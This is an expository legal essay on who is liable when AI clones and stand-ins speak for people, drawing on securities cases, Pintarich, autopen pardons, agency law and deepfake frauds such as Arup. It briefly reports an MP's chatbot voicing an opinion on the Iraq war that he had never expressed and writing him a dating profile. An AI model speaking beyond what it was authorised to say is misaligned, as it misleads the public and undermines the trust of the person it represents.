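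A company gives less protection to experts in licensed professions. A tax adviser whose AI double gives clients bad advice may be personally liable for failing to check it, even if the clients paid her company. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, sends people who cannot afford her fee to her AI double. That is a reasonable way for a coach to help more people, but a therapist who did the same would have to consider what checks her professional body expects.

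### The Customers Bank call

On 24 April 2026, Customers Bancorp, the Pennsylvania company that owns Customers Bank, held its quarterly call with analysts and investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026) reports that for nearly half an hour they heard what sounded like the chief executive, Sam Sidhu, discussing loans, deposits, a bad apartment-development deal and his hopes for AI. The real Sidhu then told them that the prepared remarks were "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me", as Burleigh quotes him. NDTV's *Not Read By Me* describes the clone as an AI-generated version of his voice. Sidhu answered the analysts' questions himself, and the chief financial officer, Mark McCollom, stressed that his own presentation "was me the whole time".

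Eric Yuan of Zoom used an avatar on an earnings call in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Executives Using AI Avatars Face a Patchwork of Regulations*, before Sidhu used a clone on one and called it a first for public companies. Yuan told his audience that an avatar was speaking, while Sidhu's listeners found out only after the clone had finished.

Nobody appears to have alleged that the clone read out anything false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has no specific rule on avatars, so a false statement would have fallen under the law on securities fraud. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities.

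In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court decided who makes a statement. Janus Capital Group had created a family of mutual funds that were managed by one of its subsidiaries but legally separate from both companies. The funds' prospectuses suggested that the manager would curb market timing, a trading practice that harms a fund's other investors. In September 2003, New York's attorney general alleged that the group had secretly permitted market timing, and within weeks the group's share price fell from $17.68 to $13.50. Shareholders sued the subsidiary because it had helped write the prospectuses.

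They lost by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a statement's maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, which means the power to decide what it says and whether and how it goes out. He compared the subsidiary to a speechwriter, who may draft every word while the speaker decides what to deliver and takes the credit or blame. He added that naming someone as the source of a statement is ordinarily strong evidence that they alone made it.

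The shareholders preferred to compare the subsidiary to a playwright whose lines an actor delivers, but the majority rejected the comparison. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought several people could make one statement together. For example, a president can make a statement through a press officer who issues it in the officer's own name.

If Sidhu approved the text of his remarks, he made them for the purposes of the rule. The clone was much like a loudspeaker. Sidhu could decide what it would say and whether to use it, listeners heard his voice, and he told them afterwards that it had spoken on his behalf. The bank probably made the remarks too, since its chief executive was presenting its results. An employee who only drafted them would be in the speechwriter's position. Sidhu would still have made the remarks if he had approved the draft without reading it, because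 he would still have had authority over it.

He would have a stronger defence if staff had loaded a script without showing it to him. The use of his voice would count against him, but he could try to prove that staff made the decision. His defence would be stronger still if a stranger had built the clone without his consent.

Analyst Kelly Motta asked about AI's effect on revenue and invited either Sidhu or his AI version to respond. Sidhu answered that he hoped to show results by the end of the year, "definitely into 2027". Suppose the clone had instead improvised a reply that AI had already added $40 million. No one at the bank would have chosen those words, so its lawyers could argue that nobody had ultimate authority over the statement and that it therefore had no maker.

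A court would probably reject that argument. In *Janus*, the justices had to choose between two legal entities that had both worked on a written document, and they had no reason to consider a statement no person had composed. The bank is the most likely maker here, because it would have decided to let the clone answer questions on a live call and could have stopped it. Sidhu could also be a maker if he had agreed to let the clone answer for him.

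Shareholders would find it much harder to prove intent. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* points out that a private claimant must prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. A court can ask what Sidhu knew when he approved a script, but if the clone improvised a figure, nobody may have known it was false. US appeals courts generally also accept a high degree of recklessness, so shareholders might succeed if the bank knew that the clone invented numbers and used it anyway. They would also have a stronger case if Sidhu heard the false figure and did not correct it.

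Someone who did not make a statement can still be liable for spreading it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Lorenzo v. SEC* describes how an investment banker, Francis Lorenzo, emailed investors two messages his manager had drafted. The messages listed a company's "confirmed assets" as $10 million, although the company had publicly acknowledged that its assets were worth less than $400,000. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that Lorenzo could be liable for knowingly sending the messages with intent to defraud.

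An employee who played a script through Sidhu's clone, knowing it was false and intending to deceive investors, could be liable in the same way. An employee who only drafted the script might not be, because the Court emphasised that Lorenzo had sent the emails. The Court also said that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone like a mailroom clerk. A vendor that didn't know the script was false, but whose software turned it into Sidhu's voice, would be much more like the clerk than like Lorenzo.

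Executives can also be liable because of their position. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, a person who controls someone liable for a securities violation can be liable too, though good faith is a defence. If the bank were liable for the clone's $40 million answer, shareholders could try to hold Sidhu liable even if a court decided that he had not made the statement.

### When the vendor is liable

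A vendor rarely owes outsiders anything under a contract. The supplier made its deal with Ana's firm, and the vendor is no more a party to it than a telephone company is to deals its customers make by phone.

A vendor that operates an AI agent for its customers faces more legal risk. Stanford Law School suggests that a court asked to treat such a company as the customer's legal agent would examine how the customer set up the system and what terms they agreed to. Some providers expressly create an agency relationship in their terms. Others may prefer to be independent contractors, because an agent owes its principal a demanding duty of loyalty. That duty would help Ana's firm more than it would help her suppliers. But the vendor is probably just a software supplier here, because her firm wrote the stand-in's instructions and runs it for its own business.

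Outsiders could also try to claim that the software was defective. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a producer that was not careless is still liable for harm from a defect, even one that arose from what the system learned after deployment. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect.

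The directive could help a patient who was injured because a doctor's stand-in told her to double a dose. It would not help either of Ana's suppliers, because it does not cover purely financial losses or compensate businesses. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

The second supplier could still claim that the vendor was negligent. A vendor in California could not defend itself by blaming the AI system's autonomy, because the state's rule against that defence applies to developers as well as users. But the supplier would first have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, which would be difficult if the vendor had never dealt with the supplier and did not know the firm's payment terms.

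### Recovering from one another

Most disputes over the vendor's share of the blame will be between the vendor and the firm, under a contract the vendor probably wrote. Standard software terms usually promise little about the accuracy of the output. They commonly exclude liability for lost profits and limit other compensation to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The law restricts some of these clauses. English courts, for example, can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a business's standard terms.

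Many software contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. A vendor may promise to cover claims that its software infringes someone's copyright, while the customer promises to cover claims arising from how it uses the software. The customer's promise matters more for a stand-in. If a supplier successfully sued the vendor over the wrong payment terms, the vendor could ask Ana's firm to reimburse it, so the firm could still end up paying the €3,000.

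What the firm can recover from the vendor will depend on what the vendor promised. If the vendor sold a spending limit as a feature that blocks any acceptance above €10,000, and the limit failed, the firm has a good claim. The firm's claim is much weaker if its own staff typed "never agree to more than €10,000" into the instructions, because the vendor may never have promised that the model would always obey. If an update made the stand-in more likely to agree, the firm could point to the vendor's hidden influence, the problem Lee raised in writing about "shadow principals", but it would need records from before and after the update to prove the change.

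A firm can also try to recover money from its own employee. According to an open textbook from Saylor Academy, an agent whose wrongful act forces the principal to pay damages must normally reimburse the principal, unless the principal authorised the act. If Ana carelessly loaded an old list of payment terms, the firm could in theory demand €3,000 from her, but not if her boss had told her to use that list.

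Employment law often softens this rule. German labour courts generally don't hold employees liable for slight carelessness, and make them pay only part of the loss for ordinary carelessness. Suing a purchasing director over €3,000 would also discourage her colleagues from letting an AI stand-in speak for them.

The named person needs protection as well. A supplier might sue Ana because hers is the only name it knows, and even a hopeless claim costs money to defend. Before she lets the firm use her likeness, she should ask it to promise in writing to cover her legal costs and any compensation she has to pay over the stand-in's statements. A self-employed expert such as Rachitsky has no employer to ask. He could seek reimbursement from Delphi, but only for whatever its terms allow, so insurance may be more useful to him.

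### Who pays for events (a) and (c)

In event (a), Ana's firm probably has to pay the supplier €38,000 for the parts. Ana owes nothing because the supplier knew which company she worked for and she guaranteed nothing. The vendor owes the supplier nothing either.

The firm's loss may be much smaller than €38,000, since it gets the parts. Suppose it has no use for them and resells them for €30,000, losing €8,000. If it pays the vendor €500 a month and the contract limits compensation to a year's fees, it can recover at most €6,000, and only if the vendor broke a promise. If the €10,000 cap appeared only in the firm's own instructions, the firm will probably bear the whole €8,000.

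In event (c), the firm pays the €3,000 unless the supplier should have known the right terms from its own contract. Ana pays nothing unless she was careless, for instance by loading the old list. In that case, an American court might let the supplier claim from either her or the firm, though it could collect the €3,000 only once. The supplier would normally pursue Ana only if the firm had run out of money.

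## Decisions and statements that must be the person's own

Ana Brandt's firm could have asked any competent employee to order parts or explain its payment terms. But the law requires certain acts to be performed by a particular person, and no one else can do them, even with permission. Lawyers call these acts non-delegable. For example, a witness cannot send a friend to court to swear to what the witness saw.

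Sam Sidhu's AI clone could read out his bank's results, but the chief executive of a US-listed company must personally certify that he has reviewed each quarterly report. SEC rules don't allow anyone else to sign the certification for him, even with a power of attorney. The requirement is meant to make him review the report, so having a stand-in sign would defeat its purpose.

### The Pintarich letter

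The best-known case about a machine and an official's decision is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office told him he owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who could use a Deputy Commissioner's powers in that official's name.

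Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

Celantano typed details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter above the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it, and Celantano never read it. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. That was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and over $300,000 less than the whole debt. Pintarich's bank lent him money on the strength of the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed the rest of the interest.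 In May 2016 the office cancelled only part of that interest.

Pintarich argued that the office could use its power to cancel the interest only once, and that it had already done so in the letter. He lost by two judges to one. Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington, in the majority, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it, and nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano mistakenly believed he could not cancel more than $75,000, although his authorisation had no limit. His belief helped to show that he had not decided to cancel over $300,000.

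There was therefore no decision, even though an officer with full authority had sent a letter that any reader would take for one. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought it would rarely happen and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not match what its officers had concluded.

Duncan Kerr, who dissented, doubted that it would be rare. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he warned that the human mental process behind a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. In his view, Celantano was like an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also noted that the bank had relied on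 the letter.

Kerr's worry seems well founded. Under the majority's test, an agency can disown more of what its systems send out if its officers think about it less. But the majority's view has some merit, because the Australian parliament had allowed the tax office to cancel interest only when it was satisfied that certain conditions applied, and a letter nobody had thought about could not show that the office was satisfied.

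Legislatures can change this. Kerr mentioned an Australian statute on business names that lets computer programs make decisions, which then count as the agency's own. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter and allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits one and the official would have had no discretion.

If an AI stand-in for the Deputy Commissioner had told Pintarich that his interest was cancelled, the majority would presumably have found no decision unless an official had actually reached that conclusion. Celantano was at least thinking about Pintarich's case when he filled in the template, whereas a stand-in could answer without any official knowing that the taxpayer existed. Kerr might have found a decision if the tax office regularly let the stand-in handle such requests.

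The case leaves open whether someone in Pintarich's position could rely on contract or estoppel. During the appeal, the judges asked Pintarich's lawyer whether he wanted to argue either. He did, but the court refused to consider them because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. Kerr agreed with the refusal, though he thought the arguments had potential merit.

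### The president's autopen

The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it". *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised that an aide could do this for him with an autopen. It relied on the old rule that a person can sign by another's hand, and cited an English ruling of 1701 that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a payment order in his name. Under this opinion, a president who is away from Washington when government funding runs out can still sign a bill in time to prevent a shutdown.

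The opinion fits *Pintarich* well because it still requires the president to make the decision to approve the bill. The two come from different countries and concern different powers. The autopen only puts the president's decision on paper, whereas in *Pintarich* the machine put a decision on paper that no person had made. Permission to use a machine to carry out a person's decision does not allow the machine to make the decision for them.

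An autopen signature is weak evidence of what a president decided, because an aide can produce the same signature without the president's approval. This became a political fight in March 2025, when Donald Trump declared that Joe Biden's pardons for members of the congressional committee on the Capitol riot, among others, were void because they were signed with an autopen. Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025) reported that experts doubted his reasoning.

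Trump's claim is weak as an argument about signatures. PolitiFact cites a 1929 Justice Department memo advising that a pardon document "need not have the president's autograph". In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution does not require a pardon to be in writing.

Whether Biden made the decisions is a more serious question. He told The New York Times in July 2025, "I made every decision," and said he had used the autopen because there were so many documents. The newspaper reported that, for the large groups, he approved the criteria and his staff worked out who met them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) later reported that officials in his administration had raised concerns about the process.

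A person can make a decision by approving criteria, if the criteria leave little to judge. If a president frees every federal prisoner over 70 who is serving time for a drug offence, a clerk or a database can produce the list. If he frees everyone who "has turned their life around", whoever draws up the list is deciding who goes free. An AI stand-in that applied the second rule would be exercising the president's power, even if he had written the rule carefully.

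Trump's own pardons have raised the same problem. *Trump, who mocked Biden's use of autopen, caught posting identical signatures* (Mustian, Slodysko and Brown, November 2025) reported that the Justice Department had posted several pardons with identical copies of his signature. This is weak evidence that he didn't approve them, because somebody can copy a signature onto a document the president did approve. The dispute over his sweeping pardon connected with the 2020 election is more serious, because the Justice Department claimed the power to decide who was covered. The Stanford law professor Bernadette Meyler said in Politico's *DOJ claims it has the power to decide* (2025) that an official, Ed Martin, would then be authorising pardons instead of the president.

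In December 2025 Trump announced that he was terminating the pardons Biden had signed by autopen. PolitiFact rated the claim that he could do so as false, because the Constitution has no mechanism for overturning a pardon. By March 2026 The New York Times had reported that prosecutors had shelved their autopen inquiry because they could not identify a crime, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026). The Justice Department, however, signalled that the inquiry was still open. A senior official conceded in Fox News' *Former DOJ official warns ‘very disturbing things’ happened with Biden’s autopen pardons* that Biden was unlikely to face charges. *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon* (Bryant, 2026) reported that in July Trump said he respected Biden's pardon of Fauci, the former government scientist. No court appears to have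 ruled on whether any of the autopen pardons is invalid.

### Relying on an official's mistake

If a private lender had sent Pintarich the same letter, it would probably have struggled to go back on it after he had borrowed money to pay. Citizens who rely on a government's mistake often get no such protection, and American law is especially strict about this.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho asked a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat. They explained that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, where winter wheat had been growing. The committee told them the whole crop qualified. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded wheat because a federal regulation excluded it. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer by five votes to four. It held that anyone who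 deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his powers, even if the official doesn't know it.

The regulation was in the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of its rules. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who tried to read all of it would never find time to plant crops.

*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder who would lose his disability pension if he earned too much. He asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn, and they gave him an out-of-date rule and leaflet. He took extra work driving a school bus, went over the real limit and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover it. Under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. If a clerk's mistake could create a right to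 be paid, the clerk would in effect be spending public money without Congress's permission. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever work against the government in claims that were not for money.

A private firm sets its own limits and can waive them. Ana's firm chose the €10,000 cap and hid it, so it is fair for the firm to bear the loss when a supplier is misled. An agency's limits usually come from a legislature, and nobody at the agency can waive them.

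Both of Ana's suppliers would get a different result if she and her stand-in worked for a US federal agency. The supplier with the €38,000 order would have to prove actual authority, because apparent authority does not bind the federal government, and a cap it had never heard of could defeat its claim. Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation, but the supplier that lost €3,000 could not do the same, because the statute that lets people sue the US government for its employees' carelessness excludes misrepresentation claims.

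In *Richmond*, the Court also worried that agencies would give less advice if they had to pay for their mistakes. That concern is reasonable when advice takes up an official's time. It is less persuasive for a stand-in that can answer a million questions at very little cost, because an agency that pays nothing for wrong answers has little reason to test the stand-in's answers.

Courts in other countries are more willing to hold public bodies to their promises. In the *Coughlan* case of 1999, the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in her care home for as long as she chose. But the authority had made that promise deliberately and had the power to keep it, so the case would help a citizen much less against a promise that an official's stand-in had invented.

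### Directors' votes

Shareholders can usually appoint someone to vote for them at a company meeting, but directors generally cannot do this at board meetings, because the shareholders elected them for their own judgement. Some companies let a director name an alternate, but the alternate is a person who takes on a director's duties. German company law lets an absent member of a supervisory board have someone else deliver their written vote, but that person cannot decide how the vote is cast.

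An AI stand-in could at most act as a director's messenger. If it listened to the discussion and then voted as it thought the director would, the director would not have voted. If a board of five passed a merger by three votes to two and the stand-in cast one of the three, discounting that vote would leave a tie, and the merger would fail.

The chief marketing officer of Wasabi stayed well within these limits. The Straits Times reports that he could not attend a board meeting, so he "presented" to it through a video of his AI avatar. The account mentions no vote. Boards routinely hear reports from managers, and a recorded avatar is similar to slides with a voice-over. But if he had been a director, the video would not have counted as attendance, because a recording cannot hear the other participants. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors can join a meeting remotely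 only if everyone taking part can hear everyone else.

An avatar that answered the directors' questions would need more care. If a director asked whether the marketing budget was overspent and the avatar wrongly said no, the board might approve another campaign. The directors would still have made the decision themselves, but based on false information, much as Ana's second supplier planned around the wrong payment terms.

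### A legislator's double

In August 2025 Mark Sewards, a British Labour MP, launched a chatbot that imitated his voice. Neural Voice, a company in his constituency, built it to answer policy questions and help with local problems while his office was closed. Sewards describes the idea as "a clever voicemail" in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*.

On its first day, the chatbot went further and commented on a subject Sewards had never discussed publicly. In PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* (2025), a reporter asked it about the Iraq war, and it replied that the decision to join had damaged public trust and made Labour more cautious about military action. Sewards explained that the chatbot was drawing on his policy positions and other answers he had given it. It also wrote him a dating profile, although he is married with two children.

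None of this bound anyone in law, because a legislator's opinion commits neither the government nor parliament. But voters choose a representative partly for his opinions, and the chatbot had just given them one in his voice that he had never expressed. He could disown it, but then voters would have reason to doubt the chatbot's other answers too.

Sewards kept tightening the limits until the chatbot responded only to key phrases, which made it much more like a scripted stand-in. He also read every transcript to avoid missing a constituent's question. He concluded that the chatbot had saved him no time, but because he read the transcripts, constituents' messages still reached their representative.

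Advice on local problems carries more legal risk than opinions do. If the chatbot gave a tenant the wrong deadline for a housing appeal, the tribunal would not have to accept her late appeal, since neither Sewards nor his chatbot can change its rules. She might try to claim against Sewards personally, but would probably have to show that he had taken responsibility for the advice. The chatbot told The Nightly that it "does not replace the direct engagement that Mark has with the community", but a tenant would be unlikely to read that as a warning to check the date.

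An earlier British project, AI Steve, came closer to handing over the decisions. According to Firstpost, constituents would have suggested and voted on what AI Steve should do as their MP, and a businessman, Steve Endacott, would have taken those decisions to parliament. If he had won, Endacott would have been the MP, free to vote against them.

Between 2020 and 2022, the US House of Representatives allowed absent members to vote through a colleague, but the member had to give exact instructions for each vote. If the rules permitted it, software could pass on a "yes" or "no" in the same way. But if the software predicted a member's vote from her record and cast it, it would be casting a vote she had never decided on.

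## Stand-ins the person did not authorise

Anyone with a laptop and some recordings can build a convincing imitation of Ana Brandt without asking her or her firm. If neither has said or done anything to suggest that the imitation speaks for them, neither is bound by what it says, however good it is.

That rule is easy to apply to a stranger's prank, but harder when the bot's builders work for the firm or when the firm authorised a stand-in and never switched it off.

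### A bot that colleagues build

Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, did not commission the "Dara AI" that his staff use to rehearse presentations. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said a team member had told him that "some teams" had built it. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) also credits Uber employees. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, asked whether he worried that they might show it to the board. Khosrowshahi answered that he had asked to see the code and a colleague had refused. HRD's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* treats this as a joke. Khosrowshahi did not say that he had approved the bot or tried to stop it.

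None of this commits Khosrowshahi or Uber to anything. Staff who rehearse with Dara AI know that the real meeting is still to come, so they have no reason to treat its approval as his. But he now knows about the bot. If teams began to treat a good review from it as permission to spend money, and he heard about this and didn't object, they could argue that his silence had authorised them, just as the garage owner's silence authorised her mechanics' discounts.

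Bots like this are now very easy to make. In March 2026 a Chinese developer released colleague.skill, free software that imitates a co-worker using their chat logs, reports and other documents. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that the developer wrote it in four hours. It inspired a "boss.skill", which evaluates proposals by the standards a particular manager applied in meetings and copies how he pushes back.

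Suppose Ana's junior buyers feed two years of her emails into such a tool and call it "Ask Ana". One of them asks it about a €20,000 order, gets the reply "fine by me" and tells the supplier that Ana has approved. Neither Ana nor anyone else who manages the firm's purchasing has said or done anything to suggest that the tool can approve orders. The supplier's claim therefore depends on the junior buyer, who is a real agent of the firm. If the firm normally lets junior buyers pass on approvals, it may be bound by what the buyer told the supplier. It would make little difference whether the buyer got the approval from the tool or made it up.

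Ana may also have grounds for objecting to the bot itself. Fu Jian, a lawyer quoted in City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), warned that chat records, work emails and work habits are personal information under Chinese law. He said that training an AI system on them without proper consent could carry a prison sentence of up to seven years. Chen is more pessimistic in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, arguing that employees copied by their employers have little of the protection that privacy, copyright, publicity and contract law seem to offer. Ana doesn't need any of these laws to show that she isn't bound by the bot, but she might need them to get it taken down.

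### After the named person has left

When an HR specialist left a gaming company in Shandong, the company trained an AI system on the specialist's chat logs and work documents. The system now answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. City News Service reports that the specialist had agreed to this and found it "kind of fun". According to The Straits Times, a start-up called Sensay plans to sell AI versions of departing employees that would stay on as a sort of consultant.

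A human agent's actual authority normally ends with the job. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the principal can revoke it or the agent can give it up, effective once the other side has notice. It also ends when the agent dies, or when the agent should realise that the principal no longer wants them to act. If a firm sells its only factory, for example, the manager who bought steel for it should know to stop ordering, even if nobody tells him.

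Apparent authority can last longer. The Restatement sets no fixed period for it. Apparent authority ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority, so it can end on different days for different suppliers. If Ana left on 1 March, a supplier who came to her farewell lunch could not rely on her authority the next day, but a supplier abroad who had heard nothing might still be able to in April.

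A firm can shorten that period by giving notice. According to an old treatise, Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, people who have dealt with the agent need direct notice, while a published announcement is enough for those who only knew of the agent's position. Ana's firm should therefore write to each of her suppliers and put a notice on its website. Just removing her from the staff page would not be enough notice for those suppliers.

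A stand-in makes this harder because it keeps answering. Each reply in Ana's name after 1 March is new conduct by the firm suggesting that she still works there. The firm could be bound by those replies on the same grounds as before she left. Ana would not be bound by them, because she took no part in them and no longer has any say over the software.

The firm's notice should also say that the stand-in can no longer agree to anything. A letter saying only that Ana has left might not stop a supplier from relying on the stand-in, because the supplier could reasonably think that the firm had kept it to place orders. The Shandong system has a similar gap. Hou reports that it introduces itself as the digital avatar of a "former employee", so nobody should think that the specialist backs its answers, but people could still think that the company does.

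Death raises a different problem for self-employed experts, because they are the principals. Under the traditional common-law rule, a principal's death ended the agent's authority at once, even if neither the agent nor the customer knew. Many modern rules give the customer more protection. Under the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), the principal's death ends the agency only for people who have notice of it. The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) also protects people who deal with the agent in good faith without knowing of the death.

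Suppose a consultant dies on a Friday, and on Sunday her AI double sells a year's access to her recorded courses for €2,000 to a customer who doesn't know she has died. Under the traditional rule, her estate would not have to provide the courses, though it should return any money it had received. Under a rule like Montana's, the customer could hold the estate to the sale.

The Restatement's version fits software badly. Under it, the principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of the death or, as against a third party, when that third party has notice. A program cannot have notice in the legal sense, so the rule, read literally, could let the double go on selling to uninformed customers for years. A court would do better to ask when the people running the consultant's account learned of her death and how soon they could have shut the double down.

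### The Arup fraud

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All were fakes, apparently made from existing recordings. The employee sent HK$200 million, about US$25 million, to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

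In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent about US$499,000 after a similar call. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment.

The executives whose faces were copied in the Arup fraud were not bound by anything the fakes said, because the executives had done nothing to suggest that the fakes spoke for them. Someone still has to bear the loss, and when the criminals cannot be found, it has to be somebody they deceived or a bank that moved the money.

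### When the bank bears the loss

In the United States, most wire transfers between businesses are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states have enacted. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025) contains New York's text. A payment order (an instruction to a bank to pay someone) counts as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law.

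An unauthorised order can also count as the customer's if the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking orders, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure for a weaker one, and agrees in a record to be bound by it, cannot complain later that it was too weak.

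Suppose Ana's firm banks in New York. The firm and its bank have agreed that the bank will call a registered number and ask for a code for any transfer above $20,000. Criminals then build a fake of the firm's finance director.

If the fake rings the bank and a clerk skips the check because the voice sounds familiar, the bank bears the loss. Nobody at the firm authorised the payment, and the bank did not follow the procedure.

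If the criminals have stolen the code and taken over the registered number, the bank may do everything right and still pay them. The firm then normally bears the loss, unless it proves under the next section of Article 4A that the criminals did not get what they needed from its own staff or systems.

If the fake appears on a video call and persuades the firm's treasurer to send the money herself, the firm bears the loss. The order was authorised because the treasurer had the power to make payments and used it, even though she was deceived about the reason. Arup's employee was in much the same position, so Arup would have had little chance of recovering the money from its bank if these rules had applied. The UK Supreme Court similarly held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), where fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 abroad, that the bank had no duty to refuse a payment the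 customer herself had clearly ordered.

Deepfakes are useful to criminals because a bank's security procedure checks that an instruction came from the customer, and a deceived employee of the customer passes that check without lying.

### A fake order sent to a supplier

Article 4A covers only payment orders. If a fake Ana orders €38,000 worth of parts, the supplier has to show that the order was the firm's. In most American states, the supplier would first try to prove that the order was the firm's own act under the attribution rule in section 9 of UETA, the model law on electronic contracts. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect* allows that proof to include how well a security procedure worked.

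Under UETA, a security procedure is only evidence of who sent the order, whereas under Article 4A, following an agreed procedure can bind a bank's customer to an order that nobody at the firm authorised. If the order arrived with a code from Ana's phone, a court would have good reason to think it came from Ana. The firm could still win by proving that a thief had the phone, unless the supplier had another ground for its claim.

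The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* adds to the rule by making a record also attributable to a person if it was the act of "the person's electronic agent". With this wording, a supplier who dealt with the firm's genuine stand-in would not have to argue that the software's act was the firm's. The wording doesn't help a supplier who dealt with a fake, because the criminals' software is not the firm's electronic agent.

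### Hacked email and shared fault

A supplier may have a better claim if the firm's carelessness helped the criminals. American judges have addressed this question in cases about hacked email. The most useful is *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio.

Beau Townsend, an Ohio car dealership, agreed to sell 20 Ford Explorers to Don Hinds, a dealership in Indiana. A hacker had got into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager, Jeff Columbro, and set up rules that sent Don Hinds's emails to Columbro's deleted items and copied them to a Gmail account. He then passed on only the messages he wanted Columbro to see. When Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, as it had for earlier deals, the hacker replied from Columbro's real address and asked for a wire transfer to a company in Texas. Don Hinds sent $736,225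 and collected the cars, and the hacker emptied the bank account.

The trial judge thought both dealerships had been careless but ordered Don Hinds to pay again because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The appeals court reversed, holding that a trial was needed to decide how far each side was responsible. If the trial court found Beau Townsend 60% responsible, for instance, Don Hinds would owe the remaining 40%, or about $294,490.

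The judges drew on two earlier cases with opposite results. In *Arrow Truck Sales* (2015), a buyer wired $570,000 to a hacker and bore the loss, because its manager had received instructions that conflicted with earlier ones and should have rung the seller to check. In *Bile* (2016), a law firm wired a $63,000 settlement to a hacker posing as the claimant's lawyer. The firm did not have to pay again, because the real lawyer had known for two days that someone was trying to divert the money and had not warned the firm.

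The judges also turned to agency law, citing the Restatement's rule on estoppel through carelessness and a 1945 Ohio case about a parking lot. The company that ran the lot had no attendant one day, so it blocked the entrance with a log and left. A 17-year-old boy took over, accepted a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. The Ohio court held that the company could be liable if its carelessness had made it look as if the boy worked there, and if the customer had taken reasonable care.

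*Beau Townsend* is a useful guide but a weak precedent. The court marked the opinion as not recommended for full publication and acknowledged that later Ohio cases had not applied the parking-lot rule consistently. Some required the company to have known about the impostor or held him out as its agent. The court's approach still seems fairer than automatically making the buyer pay twice, since only the seller could have secured Columbro's account. But it can be expensive, because the two firms may need a full trial to find out who owes what.

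### Whether a genuine stand-in makes a fake more costly

Before AI stand-ins, a slightly unnatural voice on the phone was a reason to be suspicious. A firm that gives its purchasing director an official AI double removes that warning, because staff and suppliers now expect her to sound a little artificial. The email cases do not resolve whether the firm should bear more of the loss if criminals exploit that expectation, so what follows is argument, not settled law.

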